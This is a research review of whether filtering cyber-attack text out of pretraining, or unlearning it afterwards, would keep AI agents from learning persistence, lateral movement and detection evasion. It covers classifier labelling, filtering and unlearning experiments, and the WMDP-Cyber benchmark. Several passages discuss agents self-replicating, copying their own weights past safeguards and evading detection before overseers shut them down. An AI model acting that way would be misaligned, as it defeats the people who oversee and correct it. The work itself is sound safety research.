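A classifier learns the distinction drawn by its training labels. O'Brien and colleagues gave their biology classifier a collection of offensive-security documents as examples of text to keep. A developer could train the same kind of model to remove those documents by changing their labels, and the technology for removing cybersecurity text as a whole already exists. Filtering out only the text on persistence, lateral movement and detection evasion requires finer labels, which someone has to define.

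### Documents that are hard to label

After a break-in, a company may publish an account of how the intruder got in, moved around and stayed hidden, so that others can look for the same signs. Ben Moshe put such accounts among the debatable cases. They describe all three techniques in a setting where they worked, which is a good reason to remove them, but defenders value them for the same detail. *MiST* (2026), which presents a training method for security models, used a language model to sort 7,916 blog posts. The model was instructed to leave out high-level or purely defensive commentary, and it kept the 2,995 posts that gave concrete accounts of threats, attackers' behaviour and real incidents. This supports Ben Moshe's view that software can pick out such text, but it also means that a filter would remove text that people building tools for defenders deliberately collect.

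MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes attack techniques and gives advice on detecting them. Suryanto and colleagues filed the catalogue under security frameworks, separately from offensive skills. A token-level filter might delete the descriptions and keep the advice, but the advice is hard to follow without knowing what the technique is. Intruders can also use the advice to learn what defenders look for, so an agent that wanted to avoid notice might learn more from it than from the descriptions.

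Persistence relies on the same operating system features that administrators use to start programs automatically. An administrator's guide to those features is easy to label, because it's harmless and every developer would keep it in the training data. A filter could therefore classify every such guide correctly, and the model could still learn much of how persistence works.

A remote-management tool lets a company's technicians control its computers over a network, and an intruder can use it to do the same. The two uses differ in whether the person running the tool has permission, which the source code doesn't record. Programmers' descriptions of their code don't resolve this ambiguity either. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, distinguishes three levels of danger and illustrates them with an old flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis explains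 the flaw, a proof of concept makes PHP crash, and an exploit would use the flaw for something like unauthorised access. The paper notes that public code repositories often use the last two terms inconsistently. A developer who trained a classifier on those descriptions would therefore be using inconsistent labels.

The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* mistakenly removed a forum question from a programmer who wanted to scramble a company's compiled code so that others couldn't work out how it functioned. It is less clear that a cybersecurity filter should keep the question, because malware writers scramble their code too, to get it past security software.

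### Whether there is a line to draw

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum calls the use of language models for cybersecurity "inherently dual use", since the ability to find a weakness helps both those who attack it and those who repair it. The Forum adds that capabilities considered advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice, so a label that was right when a developer applied it can become outdated.

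Lee and colleagues argue that keywords cannot separate hazardous from benign material in dual-use fields, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. They measured the overlap in biology using a model's internal representations of questions. They found that 43% of the questions from an ordinary virology test fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous questions. This measurement is based on a simplified, two-dimensional picture of one model, and it covers questions rather than documents. Published filters have worked in subjects like virology, so overlap alone doesn't make filtering impossible, but it does mean that a filter will remove some harmless text.

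There is also evidence that people can agree on labels if the distinction is narrow enough. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) sorts 1,554 requests by consensus into requests for working malicious code and requests for an explanation. A filter that applied the same distinction to documents would remove attack tools and keep explanations. It would miss a large part of its target, because much of the writing about persistence and lateral movement is explanation.

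*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates each request on five dimensions instead of drawing a single dividing line. The dimensions include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This suits a company deciding which questions its model should answer, because the company can judge each request separately. Whoever assembles a pretraining corpus, however, has to decide about each document once, for all later users and uses.

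Ben Moshe's original list also covered information about whole classes of vulnerability. Soon after the post appeared, the commenter's objection about insecure code led Ben Moshe to agree that knowledge of common vulnerabilities should probably stay in the corpus. The correction was sensible, but it shows that detecting the material is easy only after someone has decided what counts. The researchers who built the filters have mostly left that decision open. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark as their target and did not try to resolve the grey areas. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how precisely filtering can target dual-use information, and Rathi and Radford say that such information is hard to filter well.

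Ben Moshe's claim is most convincing for text that few people other than attackers and professional testers need, such as working exploits and hacking tools. It is least convincing for persistence, lateral movement and evasion, because these are close to both ordinary administration and detection. A more thorough developer could also remove neighbouring subjects. In an experiment with Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a weak filter that removed only biology articles with a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For these three techniques, the neighbouring subjects are system administration and network defence, which coding agents and security teams both need.

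*Beyond Data Filtering* also describes alternatives that cope better with labelling errors. One steers what the model learns from flagged text into a particular part of its weights during training. This helps if a label is wrong, but not if people disagree about what the right label would be. Lee and colleagues point out that changing the definition of hazard later means training the model again. Rathi and Radford found, however, that a developer could restore removed material fairly efficiently without starting over, so a filter that took out too much is easier to correct than one that left too much in.

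## What filtering experiments have shown

The third premise is that removing the text removes the skill permanently. Researchers test this by training models from scratch, some on the full dataset and some on a filtered version, and comparing them. The published experiments cover biology, medicine, weapons and viral proteins. In all of them, filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the filtered subject, usually with little loss of other abilities. Estimates of how easily further training undoes the effect vary widely, and none of the experiments tested a model on a multi-step task.

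### How much knowledge filtering removes

Anthropic's result looks small at first. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models with and without the weapons text, then gave them multiple-choice questions on dangerous science. The unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%. But a model that guesses at random gets 25%, so only the part of each score above 25% is evidence of knowledge:

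(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

By this measure, filtering removed one-third of the model's knowledge of the subject. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-fifths. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject, which left little for the filter to remove. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some cut-offs and hurting at others.

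O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on a public set of questions about biology relevant to biological weapons, and trained until the unfiltered model got about half of them right. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two stricter versions of the test. The first left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version and scored below the unfiltered model on the first. Their scores on common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology did not fall. The effect may be larger than Anthropic's partly because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too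 much text rather than too little.

One failed experiment suggests that tests of a model's knowledge can mislead. The researchers trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology, expecting the models to know even less, but their scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that text about biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess what a right answer looks like.

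Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text and expressed the resulting damage in terms of computation. They measured each model's error in predicting the next token of medical papers, then calculated how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error.

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same prediction error

In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens gave a slowdown of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Prediction improves slowly as computation grows, so a slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that the model has 7,000 times less medical knowledge. In efficient training, computation rises with roughly the square of a model's size, so the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters,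 which is very weak. Consistent with this, the filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Asked about bone cysts, one called them "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not lower them in subjects further from medicine.

The slowdown grew with model size, and others have found the same pattern. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size almost as much as unfiltered models did for non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much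 for viral ones.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that larger language models lose more when a subject is removed from their training data, in tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model is mostly learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text, while more of a larger model's improvement comes from learning particular subjects.

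If the trend continues, filtering should work better on frontier models than on any model in these experiments. But this is a long extrapolation, and the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the little that a filter misses, as Rathi and Radford warn.

The protein models also offer some evidence on how broad a filter has to be. In models with 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues compared removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans with removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries but raised the prediction error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Filtering out some virus families also had little effect on the model's performance on the others. A filter for persistence, lateral movement and detection evasion might likewise weaken a model's ability in those three techniques without affecting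 its other attack skills. Proteins are easier to filter than text, though, because a database records which virus a protein comes from, while documents have no equally clear label for the techniques they teach.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might be harder to train to avoid it. There is some evidence for this. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and whose models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text.

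To test whether filtering medical text makes refusals harder to teach, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on text with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. Filtering whole documents worked badly, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusing medical questions is easier to learn than recognising toxicity, because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic writing mostly uses familiar words.

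The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. By the same explanation, a model trained without offensive-security text might learn to refuse everything unfamiliar but be unable to tell an attack from an authorised test of the same system. An agent carrying out a task would also have to recognise when its own next step is an attack, because it doesn't receive a question that it can refuse. None of these experiments measured that ability.

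### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Researchers measure a filter's tamper resistance by how much training on the missing subject the filtered model needs to catch up with the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to increase that amount in *DETER*. They filtered out the 20% of the training text that was most medical. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also applied what they call suppression, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents.

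| Study | What the researchers removed | Largest model | Further training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Biology on Wikipedia | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |
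| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens |

These figures are hard to compare because the studies defined catching up differently. O'Brien and colleagues required their models to answer questions about biology. Glarou and Jaggi only required the filtered model to predict medical research papers as well as an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages. A filtered model can probably do much of that by learning how papers are written. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is hardly enough text to teach a model medicine.

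The twentyfold difference from suppression is therefore more informative than either amount of further training. The difference was only threefold in the smallest model (113 million parameters). Suppression reduced general ability only slightly, though it harmed ability in biology more than filtering alone did. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that both amounts are small in absolute terms. Even with suppression, the further training used only 0.01% as much data as pretraining.

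Someone who has the weights and the right text could cheaply reverse every result in the table. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at under $80 of rented processor time for their own largest model, and estimate it at under $100 for O'Brien and colleagues' models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps, the most they tried, is not very much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the text. The biology collection they used, together with related data and tests, had cost its makers over $200,000. Suitable text would be easier to get for hacking, because the developers of security models have already assembled large collections of it.

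It is unclear whether what filtering removes will be harder to restore in larger models. The protein models needed more computation as they grew, from a negligible amount at 35 million parameters to $80 worth at 3 billion. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less further training relative to their pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's figure for filtering alone hardly changed as their models grew ninefold.

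For a closed model, it matters more whether the developer's ordinary training restores the skill. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. When O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the models' knowledge of those threats did not improve.

Maiwald and colleagues found that further training partly restored the filtered capability. They took the 3-billion-parameter model pretrained without viral proteins and trained it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before that model received the same training. The training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. On a separate set of viral measurements, the filtered model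 closed only 33% of the gap.

The difference may lie in what the extra training taught. General Wikipedia text offers no practice in answering questions about pathogens, whereas the mutation data gave the protein model practice at the task researchers later tested it on, but with different proteins. Post-training a coding agent is more like the protein case, because an agent that learns to configure servers, read error messages and move files between machines is practising much of what an intruder does, on harmless tasks. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation their pretraining method creates.

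### Confining a capability to removable parameters

A developer can also let the model read about a subject and control which weights store what it learns, instead of filtering the subject out. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a version in which the researchers reserve a few per cent of the components in each layer before training. Text labelled "biology" changes only the reserved part. For some of the remaining text, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

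The method's main advantage is that it still works when some labels are missing. Unlabelled text can change the whole network, but once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text tends to change mainly that part. The researchers measured this with a small model meant to learn English and lose Spanish. Its training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after the reserved part was removed, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. This tolerance for missing labels would help with offensive-security text, which is hard to label.

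A model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, had less knowledge of biology than filtered models with the same general ability. Restoring that knowledge took as much further training as it did for a strictly filtered model. Learning everything else took 5 or 6% more computation. The evidence comes entirely from prediction error in small models, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

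Roland and colleagues gave each of several subjects its own removable module, so a company could train a single model and switch on the cybersecurity module only for customers who defend networks. In one test, they labelled only half of the training data. They measured removal by how far into its training an ordinary model reaches the same prediction error on the removed subjects, so a lower figure means more thorough removal. The modules scored 60% and ordinary filtering scored 85%, which means a filter that misses half its targets leaves a model nearly as good at the subject as an unfiltered one.

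Confining attack skills to modules that can be switched off protects better against misuse than against self-exfiltration. The developer still has the complete model and may well run it internally with every module switched on. An agent used internally would then have the attack skills that customers' versions lack. If it copied its own weights, it could copy the modules too, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have no such modules to copy.

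### The closest thing to a cyber experiment

A search of recent preprints found no study that filters cyber text out of pretraining and then tests the resulting models as agents. Some frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues report that as of 2025 none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

The closest published work is by Roland and colleagues, whose removable subjects included cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Their cybersecurity text consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. These papers made up 40 million tokens, or 0.25%, of the training data for a model with 800 million parameters. They trained some models with these papers and some without, and compared how well each predicted other papers of the same kind.

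Filtering made models worse at predicting text about the removed subjects, and the effect grew with scale. General performance, on the measure used, stayed at 99% of the ordinary model's. The published summary figures average cybersecurity with the other removed subjects, so they don't show whether cybersecurity was easier or harder to remove than, say, nuclear physics.

The experiment also removed much less than a real filter would. The models still trained on 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages and 2.4 billion tokens of program code, which the researchers did not search for security material. A model trained without any papers on intrusion could therefore still have trained on tutorials about it. In another respect the removal was too broad, because it included papers on networking and operating systems, which are useful to anyone who runs a computer system.

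Most importantly, predicting a research paper is very different from breaking into a server. Roland and colleagues note that prediction error usually tracks performance on real tasks but may not fully capture it. A model that has never read security papers will be worse at predicting them, but it might still be able to find login details on a badly configured machine, as the agents in Palisade's replication test did.

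Nobody seems to have published the direct experiment, probably because of its cost. It would require pretraining two models from scratch, alike except for the filter, for long enough that both could work as agents. The smallest model in Palisade's test had 27 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest language model in any of the filtering studies. Few organisations outside the large AI companies can afford to pretrain two models of that size for an experiment.

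### From facts to skills

Without a direct test, the case for filtering cyber text depends on how closely hacking resembles the subjects that researchers have filtered out. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, says that filtering may be better at preventing complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop a weapon, than simpler behaviour, such as producing offensive text. This seems encouraging, because replication is complex.

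O'Brien and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but fails on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts. Weapon development is complex, but it depends on facts that few documents contain. By this reasoning, filtering's success depends on how concentrated the necessary text is, and a complex ability that draws on the whole corpus would be hard to filter out.

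Replication draws on both specialized and general text. Information about how a particular security product detects intruders is precise and appears in few places, so a filter should work on it about as well as it worked on virology. However, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use facts from a passage they were given. Exploring an unfamiliar network, noticing that a command has failed and trying something else are general abilities that a model acquires from all sorts of programming text and from practice. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between safety and usefulness with strong coding ability, which is valuable to legitimate users but also useful for cyberattacks.

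The same division appears on a small scale in the protein study, where filtering worsened predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of how they affect a protein's stability. Stability presumably follows rules that hold for all proteins, so a model can learn them without data on viruses. Persistence may divide in the same way, since keeping a program running is ordinary system administration, while knowing what a defender will look for is more specific to attacks.

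Rathi and Radford point to a related weakness in the filters. A classifier finds text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at it. The two kinds of text overlap in medicine, at least as far as exams can measure, but may overlap less in hacking. A long account of tracking down an obscure software bug might teach a model more about finding weaknesses than a news story about a break-in, but only the news story would look like security text. Rathi and Radford also criticize existing tests for concentrating on knowledge rather than ability, since a filter could do well on them and still leave the ability in place.

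One reason to expect filtering to reduce success more on a long task than on an exam is that small losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 20 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each. It completes the whole attack 36% of the time. If a filter lowers the chance to 90% per step, which would look like a minor loss on a test of single steps, the agent completes the attack only 12% of the time.

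But agents can often try again. If the agent notices each failure and gets a second attempt at every step, its chance of completing the attack is 95% without the filter and 82% with it, so most of the filter's benefit disappears. An agent can retry a failed software installation and lose only time, but it often can't retry evading detection, because one mistake can alert the people who will shut it down. A modest loss of skill would therefore matter most where defenders are watching and the agent gets only one try.

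## What unlearning experiments have shown for cyber knowledge

Filtering researchers have mostly not studied cybersecurity, but unlearning researchers have since 2024. They can start from a finished model, which takes far less compute than pretraining new ones, and many of them measure the result with the same multiple-choice test, WMDP-Cyber. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on removing cyber knowledge, though unlearning has to remove material that a filtered model would never have learned.

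### What WMDP-Cyber asks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions to test their filtered models. The cyber part has 1,987 questions with four options each, so random guessing would again score about 25%.

The questions follow the stages of an attack. Most (1,242, or 63%) concern finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, which includes reading program code and interpreting network data. Another 272 concern the break-in. Only 182 (9%) cover what an attacker does afterwards, which Li and colleagues describe as keeping control of a machine without alerting anyone. Persistence and detection evasion belong in this group, and lateral movement has no category of its own. The remaining questions test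 background knowledge and how to gather information about a target.

None of the questions require the model to carry out a task over many steps, recover from a mistake or run a command. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working attack. They are more confident about a low score, which they take to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user.

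Some of the questions have little to do with attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 of them, in which the researchers judged 20 to be harmless. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, initially got 58% of the test right. If it lost all the dangerous knowledge and did as well as before on the harmless questions, its score would be

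(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%.

A method that pushes the score well below that has probably removed some ordinary computing knowledge too.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next. Li and colleagues introduced a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which retrains three of the layers so that hazardous text produces activations the later layers can't use. The training minimises a combination of two errors:

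total error = forget error + α × retain error

The forget error is the squared distance between the activations for hazardous text and a fixed random vector scaled up by a chosen factor. Reducing this error makes the activations unusually large and unrelated to what the text means. The retain error is the squared distance between the updated and original models' activations for ordinary text. Reducing it keeps the model's behaviour the same on other subjects. The number α sets the weight given to the retain error.

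For the hazardous text, Li and colleagues collected passages from GitHub and kept those that a language model rated as detailed guides to attacking computers. They had also gathered harmless writing about computing to serve as the ordinary text, but they used Wikipedia instead because RMU worked better when the two kinds of text were clearly different. As a result, the training did not specifically protect knowledge close to the subject they wanted to remove.

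The experiments used RMU to remove biology and cyber knowledge together from three open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. MMLU is a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, and the last two columns give scores on two of them.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
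| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63 → 57 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64 → 67 | 80 → 58 |

On WMDP-Cyber, the models lost roughly four-fifths of their score above chance. General knowledge hardly changed, and the changes in computer science were small for a test of only 100 questions. But in computer security, the models lost between two-fifths and two-thirds of their score above chance on ordinary exam questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much.

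### Newer results on old models

These scores are old, but researchers still test new methods on models of the same generation. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP-Cyber scores than RMU's, with slightly better general knowledge, on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Both are far smaller than the models that have replicated themselves in tests.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tests a different approach, which redirects the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, a slightly better result than RMU's, while the model's MMLU score fell by less than one point. But the weights still hold the cyber knowledge, so if an agent copied only its weights to another computer, the copy would run without this safeguard.

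### Questions about persistence and evasion

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of the techniques in the filtering proposal. The researchers used GPT-4o to write about 34,000 questions based on MITRE's catalogue, and seven doctoral students checked them. The questions cover 13 attacker goals, including persistence and detection evasion. About 8,000 of them describe a scenario and require the model to combine several techniques. The researchers used published reports on real attackers to make two models unlearn the material.

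RMU did poorly, lowering Llama-3-8B's score only from 62.0% to 58.7% and Mistral-7B's from 58.9% to 48.9%. These results may differ from Li and colleagues' because the questions and training text were different, or because of how the researchers set up RMU, which depends on choosing the right layers and strengths.

Stronger methods did more damage. One method trained the models to get worse at predicting the attack reports, while continuing to train them on harmless text. It reduced Llama-3-8B's score on attack questions to 16.8%, while its general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 62.2% to 59.8%. But its score on ordinary computer science fell from 57.2% to 30.2%, so the model would have made a poor programming assistant. Ignorance alone is also unlikely to explain the 16.8%, because random guessing would score well above that.

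Lang and colleagues also estimated each model's knowledge of each attacker goal and found that the average score could hide knowledge that survived unlearning. Two unlearning methods lowered the overall score by similar amounts, but the models still had knowledge of evading detection and gathering information about targets. In other runs, unlearning reduced knowledge of persistence as intended, but it also reduced knowledge of data structures and of how computers are organised. This fits the earlier worry that persistence is too close to ordinary computing to remove without losing other knowledge.

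They argue that retraining on a cleaned dataset cannot remove a harmful ability, because such abilities often come from many diffuse signals in the training data. This claim bears directly on filtering, but they offer it as a reason for their approach and did not test it. It is more plausible for general skills than for specific facts.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three layers, may hide knowledge more than it removes it. If the knowledge were erased, restoring it would mean teaching the subject again. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations of RMU models, and these did only slightly better than chance, which seemed to suggest erasure. But when they trained an unlearned model on the hazardous cyber text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered.

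*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed how little retraining it takes to recover unlearned knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored 42.6% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning with RMU and 27.7% after. Further training on just five examples of the material targeted for unlearning raised the score to 41.7%, recovering 94% of the loss. Five examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of varied questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues caution that their cyber results are volatile because the gap between the original and unlearned scores is small.

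Łucki and colleagues found a larger gap in biology, and a more worrying kind of recovery. RMU had reduced the score from 64.4% to 29.9%, but ten examples chosen to contain none of the removed knowledge raised it to 61.6%. Models the researchers had trained only to refuse hazardous questions recovered in much the same way. They therefore question whether unlearning is any better than ordinary refusal training.

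A model retrained on the removed material might be learning the answers afresh. To rule this out, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concluded that WMDP and similar tests detect suppressed behaviour well but cannot certify that knowledge is gone.

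To address retraining, Li and colleagues suggested that developers of closed models can apply unlearning last, just before release, so that customers have no chance to retrain the model. This protects against misuse by customers better than against self-exfiltration, because an agent working inside the company may be a version from before that final step. If the developer unlearns a model and then continues to train it on programming, the biology result suggests that the attack knowledge could return unintentionally. These failures are not evidence against filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models held up much better against further training.

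### Training a fresh model on the outputs

One response is to discard the weights where the knowledge is hidden. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this through distillation, by training a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model should learn only what appears in those outputs, so it should not pick up the hidden knowledge.

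The researchers first demonstrated the problem with small models of 100 million parameters. One had learned English and Korean, and another only English. They trained the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model, then trained both on Korean. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster. A new model trained on the same English-only outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Models that behave almost identically can therefore have very different weights.

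The researchers then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had unlearned Korean by standard methods, including RMU. Their students again resisted retraining far better than the teachers did, and in some cases nearly as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

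damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original), and β sets the size of the noise. More damage makes the model more resistant to retraining but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. That would be a considerable advantage for offensive-security text.

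The saving applies to a developer who already has an unfiltered model. A developer starting from nothing would also have to train the original model, which brings the total to 160–180% of the training steps needed to train once on filtered data. These figures leave out the compute used to run the teacher. Distillation adds less compute if the developer already plans to distill a smaller, cheaper model. But then the larger teacher still exists, with its hidden knowledge, and it may be the model the company uses internally.

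In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, which is closer to removing a skill than most unlearning tests are. Before distillation, the best method left the model with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU left 6.8% and 62%, and distilling its model also gave weaker protection. The distilled model's quality depends on its teacher's, so distillation cannot correct a teacher that has lost abilities it was meant to keep.

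The cyber results are more modest. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the recovery of WMDP-Cyber scores during retraining, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to retraining and general knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data, and they expect developers with more computing power to do better. The 60–80% figure comes from small language and arithmetic models, and nobody has shown that it holds for cyber knowledge in a large model.

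### Unlearned models as agents

A search of recent preprints found no study that tests an unlearned model as a cyber agent. The closest study tests unlearned agents on personal data. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted facts such as dates of birth, then checked everything the agent produced, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. They know of no earlier work that tests unlearning methods this way.

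When the facts were in the weights, none of the 20 published methods demonstrably removed them, and some stopped the agent from working properly. When the facts were in the prompt or a searchable store, agents revealed them in 22–86% of queries, although two standard unlearning tests would have detected no leak. Changing the weights cannot remove what an agent reads while it works. A fact such as a date of birth is much simpler than a skill, but the same limit would apply to an attack technique described in a document the agent can open.

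The closest case in cybersecurity used filtering rather than unlearning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded operational attack material from its training data and tested it as an agent on 50 hacking challenges. They also trained it to refuse cyber requests, so its score alone doesn't measure the filter's effect, and the challenges don't test persistence.

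### What a lower score means for replication

WMDP-Cyber would barely register a filter aimed only at persistence, lateral movement and detection evasion. Suppose Mixtral-8x7B, with its original score of 52%, forgot everything behind the 182 questions on what follows a break-in and nothing else. If it had done as well on those questions as on the rest, its total would fall by

(182 ÷ 1,987) × (52 − 25) ≈ 2.5 points.

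A large fall in the total would mostly reflect lost knowledge of software weaknesses. That knowledge matters much more to an agent that has to break in than to one that already has access.

The WMDP-Cyber score is also a weak measure of how well a model can act. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, scored 55.3% in Li and colleagues' tests, only about three points above Mixtral. The much smaller Gemma 2 9B later scored 58%, though in a separate test. In Palisade's experiment, agents failed most often at transferring files and getting the copied model to run, which WMDP-Cyber doesn't measure.

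The test can still show that a filter has failed. If a model trained on filtered data scored as high as one trained on unfiltered data, the filter would have left most of the tested knowledge in place. A score near chance would be better evidence of missing knowledge in a filtered model than in an unlearned one, because the filtered model would have less suppressed knowledge that the test could miss. Such a score would suggest that an agent built on the model has to look up or work out much of what an attacker knows, but the agent might still succeed in doing so.

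## Whether agents gain the skills without the filtered text

The fourth premise is that an agent trained without the filtered text will not gain attack skills some other way. The agent might work out an attack from its knowledge of programming and computer systems, or read about the technique during a task. Evidence on the first possibility comes mostly from frontier models that Anthropic chose not to train on cyber tasks, and evidence on the second mostly from the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance*.

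### Models without deliberate cyber training

Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training without reducing its other skills. It said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", in a statement quoted by Daily AI Bites. Those efforts could include removing text, leaving out practice tasks or altering the trained model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported that the model was less advanced at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level security tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder. But Mythos Preview was generally more powerful, so it would probably have scored higher even without Anthropic's efforts.

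Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvements.

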